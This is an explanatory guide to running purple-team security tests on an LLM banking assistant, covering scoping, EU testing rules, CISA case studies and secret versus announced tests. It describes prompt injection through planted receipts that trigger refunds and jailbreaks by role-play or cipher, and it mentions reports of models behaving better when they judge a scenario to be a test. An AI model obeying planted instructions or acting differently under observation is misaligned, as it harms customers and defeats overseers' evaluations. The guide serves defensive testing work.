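# Purple-team engagements for AI systems: scope, authorisation and tests meant to be detected

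## What a purple-team engagement is, and what there is to detect in an AI system

A purple-team engagement is a security exercise in which attackers and defenders work together. The attackers target a system with its owner's permission, and the two groups go through the attack step by step to identify what the defenders saw, what they missed and what to change. The name combines red and blue, the colours security staff use for attack and defence. The practice developed for company networks, but an organisation can also run one of these exercises on an AI system in service, such as an assistant that reads documents and operates other software for a customer.

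The red team, which may be people or software, carries out the simulated attack. The blue team defends the system day to day and includes whoever watches its logs and alerts. A small control team, called the "white team" in older texts, manages the test, knows all its details and can stop it. The *White Team* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines the term as either the referees of a contest between red and blue teams or a small group that knows of an unannounced attack beforehand and keeps it within bounds.

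*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets EU rules for testing financial firms, defines purple teaming as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team". It also defines flags as the key objectives that the testers try to reach. Its definition of the blue team includes only defenders who are unaware of the test, whereas in ordinary use the term also covers defenders who know about it.

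Suppose a bank has a customer assistant, built on a large language model (LLM), that handles 200,000 conversations a day. The assistant can search a document store containing fee schedules, product terms, and receipts and letters that customers upload. It can also call a refund tool, which returns up to €100 to a customer's account without staff approval. If each conversation took a minute to read, the bank would need more than 400 people reading eight hours a day to read them all. So the blue team will notice little beyond what its logs and automatic alerts show.

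### Four kinds of test

People use "pen test", "red team" and "purple team" loosely, so a buyer can easily pay for one and expect the results of another. The tests are easier to tell apart by the question each is meant to answer.

A vulnerability scan looks for possible known weaknesses in a system. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* lists scanning among the techniques that identify potential vulnerabilities, generally with automated tools. At the bank, a scanner would look for out-of-date software on the assistant's servers. The nearest equivalent for the model itself is probably a tool like garak, which features in NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*. Garak runs stored attacks against a model and reports on more than 120 categories of weakness.

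A penetration test checks whether a suspected weakness really lets an attacker in. NIST classes it as validation because the tester tries to exploit the weakness. A tester at the bank might check whether the refund tool accepts a request for somebody else's account. The work is detailed, but it often covers a single system in isolation, as the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) points out.

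A red-team test extends to the whole organisation and checks whether a determined attacker could reach something that matters, and whether anyone would notice and stop them. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's mission or business processes. The bank's red team might have several weeks to try to obtain a refund it isn't owed, using any permitted route, including a phone call to a helpful member of staff.

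In a purple-team exercise, the testers and the defenders (the blue team) go through an attack together to establish what the defenders saw at each step and what they would have to change to see it next time. The testers explain what they did, and the blue team checks what its screens and logs showed at that moment. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) states that this does not replace the confidential attack phase of a red-team test. It comes after that phase or, in exceptional cases, is used to continue a test that could not otherwise go on.

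Financial regulators call their tests "threat-led penetration testing", although by the distinctions above these are red-team tests. The Commission makes the same distinction in the preamble to its rules, where it warns firms to hire testers who can run intelligence-led red-team tests "and not only penetration tests".

### Where the practice comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams that assessed the security of classified systems. Bank regulators later took up the idea and added intelligence, so that the attackers copy the methods of groups likely to target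 the firm being tested. Britain's scheme, CBEST, reached its tenth anniversary in 2024, the year of the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), and the Bank's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on further tests since then. TIBER-EU is the European counterpart. The EU then put such tests into law with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022). The Commission's detailed rules of 2025, which follow TIBER-EU, require every such test to close with a purple-teaming exercise, no later than ten weeks after the attack phase ends.

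Regulators wrote these rules for financial firms, so applying them to AI systems is an adaptation. The DORA articles deal with ICT systems in general and have no provisions specific to AI, so they are not a standard for testing language models. The ECB says that organisations of any type or size can use its framework, in finance or elsewhere, so borrowing the method is reasonable. But even the invented bank might have no duty to test its assistant this way, because DORA's testing duty falls mainly on systemically important banks and the test has to cover critical or important functions, which a customer chat may not support.

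### Two terms with double meanings

"AI red teaming" can mean two different jobs, which NVIDIA calls content-based and security red teaming. Content-based red teaming tries to get a model to produce output that breaks an explicit or implicit contract for its behaviour, such as an insult, biased advice or instructions for a crime. Ethics or legal experts need to judge the results. Security red teaming attacks the whole system around the model, including its documents, tools and accounts, to steal or alter something. It tests traditional properties such as confidentiality and integrity, and requires people with a security background. NVIDIA advises everyone to specify which kind they mean, because different audiences make different assumptions.

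In *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of practitioners, one participant described red teaming as simulating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems, while a risk-management expert compared it to content moderation. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) uses the term to cover both safety and security. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming focuses too much on flaws in individual models and too little on the systems in which people use them.

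If a customer badgers the bank's assistant into promising a mortgage rate that the bank never offered, that is a content failure but not a break-in. NVIDIA's list of such failures includes promises made on the model owner's behalf. An uploaded receipt that causes the assistant to pay out money is a security failure. A purple-team engagement can cover both kinds, provided that a defender had a chance to see the attack. This excludes much content red teaming, which may produce only a list of prompts and bad answers.

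"Purple teaming" also has a second meaning. In machine-learning papers, it often refers to a training loop with no human defenders. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for software that finds attacks that work on a model, followed by adversarial training. The blue half of the exercise is this adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on those attacks before release.

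*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes a similar loop. The researchers fine-tuned three models on attacks generated by their method, then ran the method again. On the Granite model, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 33.7% and 75.9%. On Llama it fell by at most three percentage points, although the attacks needed two to four times as many queries. These results are useful for judging how well a model resists one attack method, but the experiment had no security team, so they don't show whether one would have noticed the attacks that still worked. Retraining may well be one of the repairs that comes out of a purple-team engagement, but a bank that bought only the training loop would learn nothing about its own alerts.

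### The path of a request

How a request moves through the assistant determines what the bank's blue team could see. He and colleagues describe an agent, a model that acts in steps with tools, as a loop. The model starts with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the user's task. At each step it writes some text and may call tools, and whatever the tools return is added to what it reads at the next step. The run ends when the model makes no further calls. He and colleagues treat the system prompt and the user's task as trusted, and everything from outside as untrusted. A bank has to be more suspicious, because its users are members of the public and one of them may be the attacker.

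A deployed assistant has filters and monitoring around this loop. Suppose a customer writes that the bank has charged a €12 card fee twice, attaches a receipt and asks for the money back. An input filter checks the message, and the assistant retrieves the fee schedule and the receipt from the document store. The model reads both and calls the refund tool, which pays €12 and returns a confirmation. The model then drafts a reply, which an output filter checks before the customer sees it. Each stage can write to a log, and rules that run over the log can raise an alert. In a step called triage, a human reviewer decides whether the alert reflects a real attack.

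| Point in the path | What it can record | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Message, attached files, account, time | Whether the customer wrote the text or pasted it from elsewhere |
| Input filter | Score, decision, version of the filter | Anything that enters later, such as a retrieved document |
| Retrieved documents | Passages that the search returned, who uploaded each file and when | Whether the model acted on a passage |
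| Model | The full text it received, the text it wrote, model version | Why it produced that text |
| Tool call | Function, account, amount, result | Whether the customer asked for it |
| Output filter | Score and decision on the reply | Actions that the assistant has already taken |
| Log | All of the above, ideally under one conversation number | That anything is wrong |
| Alert | Which rule fired, when, on which conversation | Attacks that no rule covers |
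| Human reviewer | Decision, reason, time taken | Conversations that never raised an alert |

The middle column lists records that an assistant could keep, and which ones a particular assistant does keep depends on what its engineers switched on. If a filter logs only the messages it blocks, the blue team has no score to study for an attack that fell just under the threshold. If the document search logs the query but not the passages it returned, the team cannot tell what the model had read when it made a strange refund.

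For this bank, the tool call is probably the most valuable record. It has a few fields with known normal values, so a refund to an account that does not belong to the customer in the conversation stands out without anyone having to interpret text. Other attacks show up only when someone joins the records. A €90 refund looks ordinary until someone reads it alongside a message in which the customer asked about opening hours. The table includes a conversation number to make this possible, because adding one later is tedious. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to check at the design stage that a system's makers have built observability into its architecture. If a bank has skipped this step, a purple-team session there may spend much of its time discovering that the logs do not exist.

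### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection, one of two common classes of attack on assistants of this kind, is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because, according to He and colleagues, language models cannot reliably distinguish between user instructions and external data. In the indirect form, the text sits in a document, web page or tool result that the assistant fetches during a legitimate task. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the American bank Capital One, describes how an attacker can add malicious documents to a knowledge source, where they take effect only when the system retrieves them. The damage can therefore occur days after the documents are planted. At the invented bank, a document planted in one customer's conversation could also cause damage in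 another's, if the search reaches files that other people uploaded.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt to get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Purpura and colleagues' survey includes role-play, in which the user talks the model into a persona with looser rules, and disguise, in which the user writes the request in a cipher or a language that the safety training barely covered. Some jailbreaks take a single message, but others build up over a conversation from harmless-looking questions, and a detector that scores one message at a time could easily pass every question.

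The right response also differs. Refusing is enough to deal with a jailbreak. With indirect injection, the customer has made a legitimate request, so the assistant has to ignore the planted text and still use the rest of the document to finish the job. He et al. note that halting can prevent the unauthorised action while leaving the user's task undone. If the assistant halted in the €12 fee case, the customer would be protected from the attack but still out of pocket.

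Jailbreaks and prompt injections also leave evidence in different places. A jailbreak tends to show in the user's messages and the model's replies, which filters check. An indirect injection can leave both looking clean and show up only in a retrieved passage and a tool call. The classes overlap, since a customer can type an injection straight into the chat, but a bank that relied only on input and output filters, even good ones, would be covered much better against jailbreaks than against planted documents.

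Seeing the attack is only part of the defence. For the joint session after a red-team test, the ECB suggests walking through attack steps that went wrong for the defenders in one of five ways. With a planted receipt that triggers a refund, they would look like this at the bank:

- The attack left nothing in the logs, because the document search does not record the passages it returns.
- The passage is in the log, but no rule looks there.
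- A rule raised an alert on the refund, and the reviewer closed it as a customer's mistake.
- The reviewer recognised the attack and froze the account in that conversation. The receipt stayed in the document store, and the next search found it again.
- The reviewer deleted the receipt, which did close the route, an hour after the money had gone.

In all five cases the attacker gets the refund, but the repairs have little in common. The engineers who run the document search need to fix the first, whoever trains the reviewers needs to fix the third, and the last may require delaying refunds, which honest customers will dislike.

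## Choosing between a secret and an announced test

Before anyone plants a receipt in the bank's document store, the control team has to decide whether to tell the blue team about the attack. In a secret test, the defenders hear about the attack only after it ends, while in an announced test they know about it as it runs.

A secret test measures whether defenders notice an attack and respond without prompting. A reviewer who has 150 alerts to clear and doesn't know about the test will handle an odd refund as she usually does, which is what the bank wants to observe. An announced test measures this poorly, but it works well for finding out why an alert never appeared. The red team can give the exact minute of each step, and the blue team can check its records, fix a rule and ask for the same attack again that afternoon.

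Defenders who know about a test tend to look better than they are. The European Commission justifies secrecy on the grounds that security staff who know of a test are likely to be more observant and alert than usual, which alters the result, but it doesn't quantify the effect. Defenders could also perform worse if they suspect a test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022) warns that defenders who suspect an attack isn't genuine may change their attitude and stray from their normal procedures. A reviewer who assumes that suspicious activity is part of the test could let a real thief through.

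A weakness of secret tests is that if nobody detects the attack, the blue team has nothing to learn from. The bank knows that the money went out, but it finds out which part of its defence failed only when the two teams replay the attack together afterwards.

### Two tests that CISA published

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team tests on American organisations and has published detailed accounts of some of them. The two tests described here targeted ordinary computer networks, so they are evidence about defenders in general, not about language models.

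In 2022, a large critical infrastructure operator with sites across the United States asked for a red-team test. CISA (2023) describes the three-month test in advisory AA23-059A. In the first phase, the red team tried to get in and stay in unnoticed. It sent tailored emails to seven people and fooled two of them, then fooled another person with a second round of emails. It then moved across several sites to workstations connected to the operator's sensitive business systems. A request for a second login factor kept it out of one system, and it ran out of time to try its plan for another. The team saw no sign during this phase that anyone had detected it.

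The red team then stopped hiding and carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response. For each one, CISA lists which tools should have detected it and what the defenders should have done next. The team sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data out of the network, locked several administrators out of their accounts, and created an account with administrator rights over the whole domain. Nobody reacted to these three actions or to seven of the others.

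The remaining three actions provoked a response. The operator stopped a bulk collection of directory data before it finished, isolated the machine and sent it for forensic examination. Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file. Four users reported a simulated ransomware attack to the defensive staff. CISA states in its summary that the organisation did not detect the red team even when the team was trying to trigger a response. That claim is too strong given these three responses. CISA is more careful in the findings of the same advisory, where it says that most of the actions failed to provoke a response. Still, of the three responses, only isolating the machine looks much like the work of a security team.

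The organisation ran regular penetration tests and invested in fixing the problems they found. In this engagement, the testers found no easily exploitable service among more than three million internet addresses, and they couldn't crack the password of any of the 610 service accounts whose scrambled passwords they had obtained. Those regular tests had probably made the organisation hard to break into, without revealing how little its defenders would see once someone got in.

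The provoked phase is worth copying. If the testers write down beforehand which alert each action should raise, a missing alert is a fairly precise finding. But an entry of "no reaction" in a table doesn't explain why the alert was missing, and the other case is more useful for finding that out.

In advisory AA24-193A, CISA (2024) reports on a test of a large federal agency that lasted about eight months in 2023. The red team worked in secret for five months and then with the defenders for three. It entered one part of the network through a web server that lacked a security update, and another through a phishing email. It gained control of the agency's whole Windows domain and a route into partner organisations. After reaching its goals, it switched to a wider and often less sophisticated mix of methods, hoping that someone would notice. When it notified the security operations centre, the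 staff who watch for attacks did not appear to be investigating any of its activity.

Talking to the defenders turned up a more complicated story:

- Security software had caught several of the red team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but the defenders' daily routine did not always include reading its alerts.
- System administrators had noticed strange behaviour and spent weeks looking into it. The security operations centre knew nothing about this. The red team did, because it could watch the administrators searching, and it simply moved its foothold and carried on.
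- The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days.
- Nobody on the defending side monitored one type of outgoing traffic, because they believed their parent organisation was doing it.

CISA describes the red team as undetected throughout the secret phase, although software had flagged some of its tools and administrators had noticed something wrong at some point in the assessment. An agency that stopped at the secret phase might well have bought a better detector, when it needed someone to read the alerts from its existing one.

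During the three joint months, the testers met the agency's technical staff every week but withheld the file names and addresses they had used, so that the defenders would have to develop and test their own detection methods. Withholding these details seems right, because when the defenders wrote rules to match one of the red team's tools, the rules found several similar files but missed all six of the other toolkits. CISA reports measurable improvements in response times from the joint work but does not state how large they were.

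Neither case compares secret and announced testing directly, since nobody ran the same attacks against defenders who had been warned. CISA also both ran the tests and wrote up the results. The cases still give a reason to budget for both phases, because at the agency three months of conversation substantially changed the verdict reached after five months of secret testing.

### What the EU rules require

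A bank under a DORA testing duty has little choice, because the European Commission's rules make secrecy the default. Article 4 restricts knowledge of a planned or running test to people who need it: the control team, the bank's management body, the testers, the firm that supplies the threat intelligence, and the supervising authority. Where possible, these people refer to the test only by a code name. The control team must consult the authority's test managers before it involves any member of the blue team.

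Under Article 11, the active attack must last at least 12 weeks. The European Commission bases this minimum on experience with TIBER-EU and intends it to give testers enough time to go through every stage of an attack and reach their flags. Secret testers have to move slowly, and they sometimes get stuck. The control team may then give them a "leg-up", such as a piece of information or a working account, so that they don't spend the whole 12 weeks trying to get in.

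Under Article 11(9), if a member of staff or someone at a supplier spots the testers, the control team consults the testers and proposes a way to continue the test while keeping it secret. The test managers must validate the proposal. The ECB suggests using a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or freezing the red team's activity until the defenders relax. It adds that testers often waste the freeze by returning with the same method the defenders have just caught. The ECB's 2022 guidance also advised planning the noisiest attacks for last, which takes no extra effort and is good advice for any secret test.

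A secret test may not count towards a bank's testing requirements if the blue team finds out about it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* covers the significant banks for which the ECB is the testing authority. If a control team at one of these banks suspects that the blue team knows, it should inform the test manager immediately. The authority may then refuse the attestation, the document confirming that the bank has met the requirements. The bank can still continue the test for its own benefit.

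Under Article 11(10), the leader of the control team may suspend a test if exceptional circumstances put data, assets or critical services at risk. The test may continue as a "limited purple teaming exercise" only if it cannot continue in any other way and the authority agrees beforehand. Time spent on this exercise counts towards the 12 weeks.

The ECB's guidance lists more occasions for this than the article's wording suggests. Its examples include a secret that can no longer be kept, a real cyberattack during the test, and defenders who have already called the police. The article mentions only risks of harm and disruption. Since the ECB points out that only DORA and the Commission's rules are legally binding, a bank whose only problem is lost secrecy should probably raise the point with its test manager early.

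### Three forms in between

The ECB's 2025 guidance describes three ways to continue a test once the blue team has to know something about it. These are fallbacks for a bank under the EU rules, but an organisation testing voluntarily could pick one from the start.

**Catch-and-release** is useful when defenders keep catching the testers near the end of a test. Suppose the bank's reviewers have frozen three of the red team's customer accounts in a week, and the testers still haven't shown whether a planted receipt can trigger a refund. The control team tells the reviewers that a test is under way and opens a channel between them and the testers. When a reviewer sees a suspicious refund, she reports the conversation number there. If the testers confirm that it is theirs, she unfreezes the account and the attack continues. If they say it isn't, she handles it as real fraud.

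The teams have to agree in advance which systems are covered and which responses the defenders must never skip. The blue team doesn't have to know which scenarios are being tested or that the exercise is a formal TIBER test. This preserves some surprise, but the reviewers now know there is something to find, so the bank shouldn't count anything they catch later as unprompted.

A **collaborative proof of concept** is for an attack step that the red team can't safely try alone on the live system. For example, the bank's testers might suspect that one document could trigger refunds in hundreds of conversations. To protect real customers, testers and engineers would run the risky part on a test copy with dummy accounts and work through the rest on paper. This can produce strong evidence of a weakness, but almost none about how vigilant the defenders are.

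In a **war game**, each side knows what the other is trying to do. For example, the red team has to get an undeserved refund into a named account by Friday, and the blue team has to stop it. The ECB sees this as an option when a secret test is discovered very early, and says the main difference from catch-and-release is that the blue team knows the flags. The European Commission instead emphasises complex scenarios that test strategic decisions.

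War games show defenders at close to their best, so a loss is informative. If reviewers who know the target account and the deadline still miss the refund, the bank has little need for a month of secret testing to find out whether they would have caught it without warning.

### Telling the test from a real attack

While a test is running, someone has to be able to tell the testers from real attackers. Security staff do this by checking suspicious activity against the record of the test to see whether the red team caused it, which they call deconfliction. In the federal agency's case, someone published code for exploiting the web server's flaw about two weeks after the red team had used it to get in, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw. An alert about the agency's server could therefore have meant either a test or a break-in. The advisory doesn't specify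 whether the third party exploited the flaw on the agency's network.

In an announced test, the defenders can ask whether suspicious activity is part of the test, but in a secret one the control team has to learn of their question without revealing the answer to the blue team. At the bank, the red team could record each action as it happens, with the time, customer account, conversation number and any file it uploaded. The control team could include someone who would see serious alerts anyway, perhaps the head of fraud operations. The ECB recommends that at least one member of the control team be placed to learn of any detection. Under the European Commission's rules, the testers also watch the blue team's activity and report possible detections to the control team.

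When an alert comes up, the head of fraud compares it with the red team's record. If nothing matches, the bank is under real attack, and the control team will probably pause the test so that the defenders can concentrate. If the alert does match, she says nothing and lets the investigation run, because the bank wants to observe it. She steps in only when the investigation is about to do damage, for instance because a reviewer wants to call the police or shut down the assistant for every customer. Article 4 makes the control team responsible for containing an escalation where needed.

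If she asks for details of every real attack but goes quiet when the attack is a test, her staff will soon learn to tell the two apart, so she needs to ask the same questions, at the same speed, in both cases. Test messages should not carry a marker to make them easy to find later, because a reviewer could see it, an engineer could write a rule for it, and the model would read it. Instead, the control team should keep a list of test conversations outside the system under test.

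Even a careful record of the test won't explain every alert. During a real customer's search, the assistant might retrieve the red team's planted receipt and send money to the wrong person. The file would match the record even though the harm was real, so the control team has to check who was in the conversation as well as which document the assistant read. Deconfliction also depends on people reporting what they notice. At the federal agency, administrators investigated strange behaviour for weeks, but their findings never reached the security operations centre and nobody submitted them for deconfliction. If a real intruder had caused that behaviour, it would have gone unreported in the same way.

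### The cost to the people being tested

A secret test uses people who haven't agreed to take part. At the infrastructure operator, the red team built rapport with some targets by email until they accepted an invitation to an online meeting, which led them to a malicious download. The fake ransomware was presumably unpleasant for the four users who reported it. At the federal agency, administrators spent weeks pursuing an intruder that was actually a government red team.

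How much harm this does is hard to say, and probably depends largely on what happens afterwards. Suppose a reviewer at the bank closes the alert on a planted receipt, then reads about it in a report that has also gone to her manager. She may conclude that the bank runs secret tests to catch her out. She might then escalate everything to be safe, or hide her mistakes, and either would make her worse at the job the test was meant to improve. She may also have a fair defence, since hardly anyone would recognise an attack from an alert that showed only an amount and an account number.

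A few precautions take little effort. The bank can tell all staff once that it sometimes runs tests without notice, without giving dates. It can speak to the people involved before it circulates any results, and write up the finding without a name, as "the reviewer saw no link to the uploaded file". It can also rule out cruel lures such as fake redundancy notices. The ECB wants contracts with testers to forbid blackmail, threats and bribery of employees, which is a minimal requirement but useful to have in writing.

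The ECB notes that defenders may find it difficult to switch from fighting the red team to cooperating with it after a secret test. It asks the testers to lead by example, by explaining thoroughly what they did and acknowledging what the defenders did well. The red team needs the defenders' knowledge in the joint session and will learn very little from them if it gloats.

Secret tests also take up working time, since every test alert a reviewer investigates takes minutes away from real customers. This is a reason to run a few well-chosen attacks instead of hundreds, at least on days when people have to deal with the results.

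### What changes with an AI system

Announcing a test does not change the score an input filter gives a message, provided that nobody changes the filter's settings beforehand. The bank can therefore test its filters openly, with the engineers in the room, and get the same results as it would from a secret test.

An engineer who knows a test is coming may change the filter's settings to improve the result. Suppose the filter normally flags 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). At 200,000 conversations a day, that makes about 200 false alarms. If the engineer lowers the threshold before the test, the filter catches more attacks but also flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, or about 1,000 a day. At three minutes each, the reviewers' daily work on false alarms rises from 10 hours to 50. The bank could manage that for a week and get an excellent test result for a configuration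 it could never sustain in normal operation.

Secrecy therefore matters for the people who tune the detectors and those who triage the alerts. For a test of the filter alone, the control team only needs to record the filter's version, threshold and rules before the announcement and check them again at the end. But if the bank retrains a filter on recent traffic, or blocks an account after several warnings, early attacks can change how the system treats later ones, whether or not anyone knows about the test.

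The split leaves less to test in secret than there would be on a company network. The red team can openly try thousands of attack variants against the filters. It then needs to send only a handful through the live assistant in secret, to see how people respond to them.

The target model is an unusual case because it reads what the testers write. Since 2025, AI developers and outside researchers have reported that the written reasoning of some advanced models includes remarks that a scenario looks like a test. Some experiments have found that models behave better when they judge a scenario to be a test. Much of this evidence comes from artificial situations designed to tempt a model into misconduct, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a customer assistant handling a forged receipt.

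If the assistant can tell that it is being tested, the bank may get the same misleadingly good result as it would from warned staff. The assistant might ignore the instructions in a receipt from "Test Shop" made out to "Jane Sample", but follow the same instructions in a receipt that looks real. Telling the blue team about a test doesn't tell the model, unless someone mentions it in the system prompt or labels the files. So even in an announced test, the red team should use plausible names and amounts, and ask for the refund as a customer would. A collaborative proof of concept needs particular care, because a test copy full of dummy accounts gives the model many clues that it is being tested.

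The bank can check fairly easily whether the model responds to signs that it is being tested. The red team runs the same attack with and without obvious signs of a test, repeating each version many times because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the success rates differ clearly, the model is responding to the signs, and the bank should discount results from tests that contained them. If the rates are equal, the bank has some reassurance, but only about the particular signs the team tried. It gets little assurance from a model that never mentions a test in its reasoning, because the model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

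### Which test to choose

| Situation | Suitable form | What the bank still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked that the logs exist | Announced | Whether reviewers would notice an attack unprompted |
| The bank wants to know how well a filter detects attacks | Announced, with the filter's settings recorded and unchanged | What reviewers do with its alerts |
| The bank wants to know whether reviewers notice and respond | Secret, then a replay | Why they missed an attack, until the replay |
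| Reviewers have never seen this class of attack | Announced first, secret some months later | How they would have done without the practice |
| Defenders keep blocking the testers near the end | Catch-and-release | Whether later catches would have happened unprompted |
| A step is too dangerous for the live system | Collaborative proof of concept | Whether anyone would have seen it in service |
| The secret comes out early | War game, or a postponed test | How defenders perform on an ordinary day |
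| A real attack starts during the test | Pause, and tell the blue team as much as it needs to separate the two | Whatever the unfinished scenarios would have shown |
| DORA requires the test | Secret, with at least 12 weeks of active testing | Why defenders missed steps, until the replay |

The invented bank is testing its assistant voluntarily, so it can mix these forms. First, an engineer follows one harmless €12 refund from the customer's message to the payment and checks that every stage left a record in the logs. This looks like routine maintenance, so it doesn't reveal that a secret test may follow. If a record is missing, the bank fixes that first, because a secret test would cost more and only find the same gap again.

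The red team then secretly tests the reviewers and the refund tool for four weeks. That should be enough for one assistant and one flag, an undeserved refund paid into an account the red team controls, though a test of the whole bank would need far longer. The red team starts with quiet attacks. In the last week it gets louder on purpose, as CISA's testers did, and writes down beforehand which alert each attempt should raise. If a reviewer catches the testers in the first week, they stop for a few days and come back by another route. If they are caught in the fourth week, the control team switches to catch-and-release.

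The control team then tells the blue team, and the two sides work together for the next two weeks. The filters get their own announced test in that period, with the settings they had on the first day of the secret phase.

There is a decent case for skipping the secret month if the head of fraud already knows that half the alerts go unread on weekends. She can spend the money on weekend reviewers instead and test them in secret next year.

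## Writing the scope

The control team has settled on four weeks of secret testing, followed by two weeks of joint work. Before the red team starts, the control team writes a scope document that states what the test covers and excludes. This document is the core of the rules of engagement, the written terms that set out what testers may do, to which targets and when, and under what conditions they must stop.

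Because the first phase is secret, the engineers who know the assistant best usually can't see the document. The control team therefore needs someone who can look up the assistant's settings without asking a colleague.

### The decision and the claim

The document opens with the decision that the test will inform, which is whether the bank will let the assistant keep paying refunds of up to €100 without staff approval. This rules out tests that have no bearing on refunds, such as trying to get the assistant to swear at a customer. That would be embarrassing, but it can wait for another test.

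The control team should also write down what decision each result would lead to. For example, if one undeserved refund goes out and no reviewer notices within an hour, staff will handle all refunds above €20 until the bank has fixed the problem. If the bank sets this rule only after seeing the results, whoever likes automatic refunds will find reasons to call the attack unrealistic.

The scope next states the claim under test. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes a five-step process that begins with developers stating clearly what requirements their safeguards are meant to satisfy. The paper concerns developers of the most advanced models, who want to stop users from extracting harmful information or actions. A bank with a chat assistant has different concerns, but the first step also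 applies well there.

A useful scope states a claim that a test could refute, such as "No customer can get a refund that the bank does not owe, and if one does, a reviewer closes the route within an hour." "The assistant is secure" is useless as a claim because nobody can say what result would refute it. Either half of the refund claim can prove false, and a purple-team test needs both because the second is about the defenders.

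UK AISI has also published an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. In it, a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards. The bank can use the same measure by recording the hours the red team spends on each attack. If stealing €100 takes three days of skilled work, a fraudster will probably choose another target.

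### The exact system

"The customer assistant" is the name of a product that may behave differently next week. For the test, the system consists of at least:

- the model's exact version and its settings, including the one that controls how much its answers vary
- the system prompt, word for word
- each filter's version and threshold, and whether it blocks, only logs or is off
- the document collections that the assistant searches, who can add to them, and how often the search index updates
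- anything the assistant remembers from one conversation to the next
- each tool, with its limits and the accounts it can touch
- the alert rules, and the number of reviewers on each shift

The scope needs to include the model's version as well as its product name, because a provider may use the same name for successive versions. It also needs to include whether the assistant has memory across sessions, because an attempt on Monday can affect one on Tuesday if the assistant remembers it.

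Scopes usually describe tool permissions in too little detail. If the refund tool runs with the customer's own access rights, a planted instruction can move money only where that customer could have moved it. If it runs under a service account that can pay anyone, the model's judgement may be the only protection for every other account. A scope that lists only "refund tool, up to €100" does not show whose access rights the tool uses.

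The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025) recommends that testers check whether an agent gives up temporary permissions once a task ends, and whether it can combine permissions from several tasks to do something that none of them allowed.

### When the system changes halfway through

Suppose the red team captures a flag in 8 of its first 20 attempts. The provider then updates the model without telling the bank, and only 2 of the next 20 attempts succeed. The overall rate of 25% describes neither version of the assistant. The drop may be due to the new model, to luck, or to the red team having used its best ideas first. If nobody recorded the model version, the bank may well credit its reviewers with the drop.

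Disabling a filter confuses the results in a different way. Suppose an engineer turns off the input filter for an afternoon because it keeps blocking customers who paste in long letters. Attacks that afternoon get further than usual, and the filter raises no alerts. The reviewers may then be criticised in the report for missing alerts that never existed.

Leaving a filter on can also make the results misleading if the bank wants to know how well the model itself resists attacks. With 0 captures in 20 attempts, the model may have resisted every attack or the filter may have blocked them all. To find out which, the testers have to run the same attacks on a copy with the filter off.

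The control team can't order a six-week freeze on all settings during the secret phase without making the engineers wonder why. Instead, it can read the change log every day, have version numbers logged with each conversation, and report results from before and after a change separately. Changes other than model updates count too. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes newly linked tools and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among significant changes after deployment.

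OWASP, a nonprofit software-security foundation, describes another check in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025): testers can send a fixed set of prompts at intervals to see whether the model has drifted. The bank could ask the same ten harmless questions every morning. This would catch only large changes, since the answers vary a little anyway.

### The attacker and the flags

The bank's assumed attacker is a fraudster with a genuine customer account, an ordinary computer and no help from staff. The scope must also specify what the testers know. OWASP points out that black-box testing, in which testers know only what an outsider could, doesn't suit every system. Where a model is deeply integrated into business processes, testers may learn more with some inside information or from a starting point inside the system. The bank could give its testers no inside information at first, then give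 them the list of tools if they have made no progress after a week. It should mark any capture after that as assisted, because an assisted capture is weaker evidence of what a real fraudster could do.

OWASP recommends MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, as one starting point for choosing scenarios. The catalogue helps the red team remember routes it might otherwise forget, but it doesn't show which ones matter to the bank. It is better to start from what the fraudster wants and then look up techniques that could achieve it, because working through the whole catalogue produces a long list of tests, many of them irrelevant to refunds.

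Tests under the European Commission's rules must include at least three scenarios, and at most one may be based on a forward-looking, possibly fictional threat rather than on intelligence about real attackers. The same limits make sense for AI systems, where speculative attacks are easy to invent.

A flag needs proof that a third party could check. The red team captures the refund flag only when the money arrives, even if the assistant has promised a refund. For the data flag, the control team sets up a second test customer with an invented balance, and the red team has to get the assistant to reveal that balance, so nobody needs to see a real customer's data.

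### Methods, data and dates

The scope should describe methods by class, in enough detail that whoever signs it understands what they are allowing. "Prompt injection" alone is too brief, since a manager may not realise that it includes uploading a file which the assistant could retrieve for somebody else. Exact attack texts would be too detailed, because the red team has to adapt as it goes. The Commission wants the test plan to list allowed and forbidden techniques, along with ethical limits on deceiving staff. It also bars testers from making uncontrolled changes to a firm's information. Planting a document changes the bank's information, so the red team has to list every document it plants and be able to remove it.

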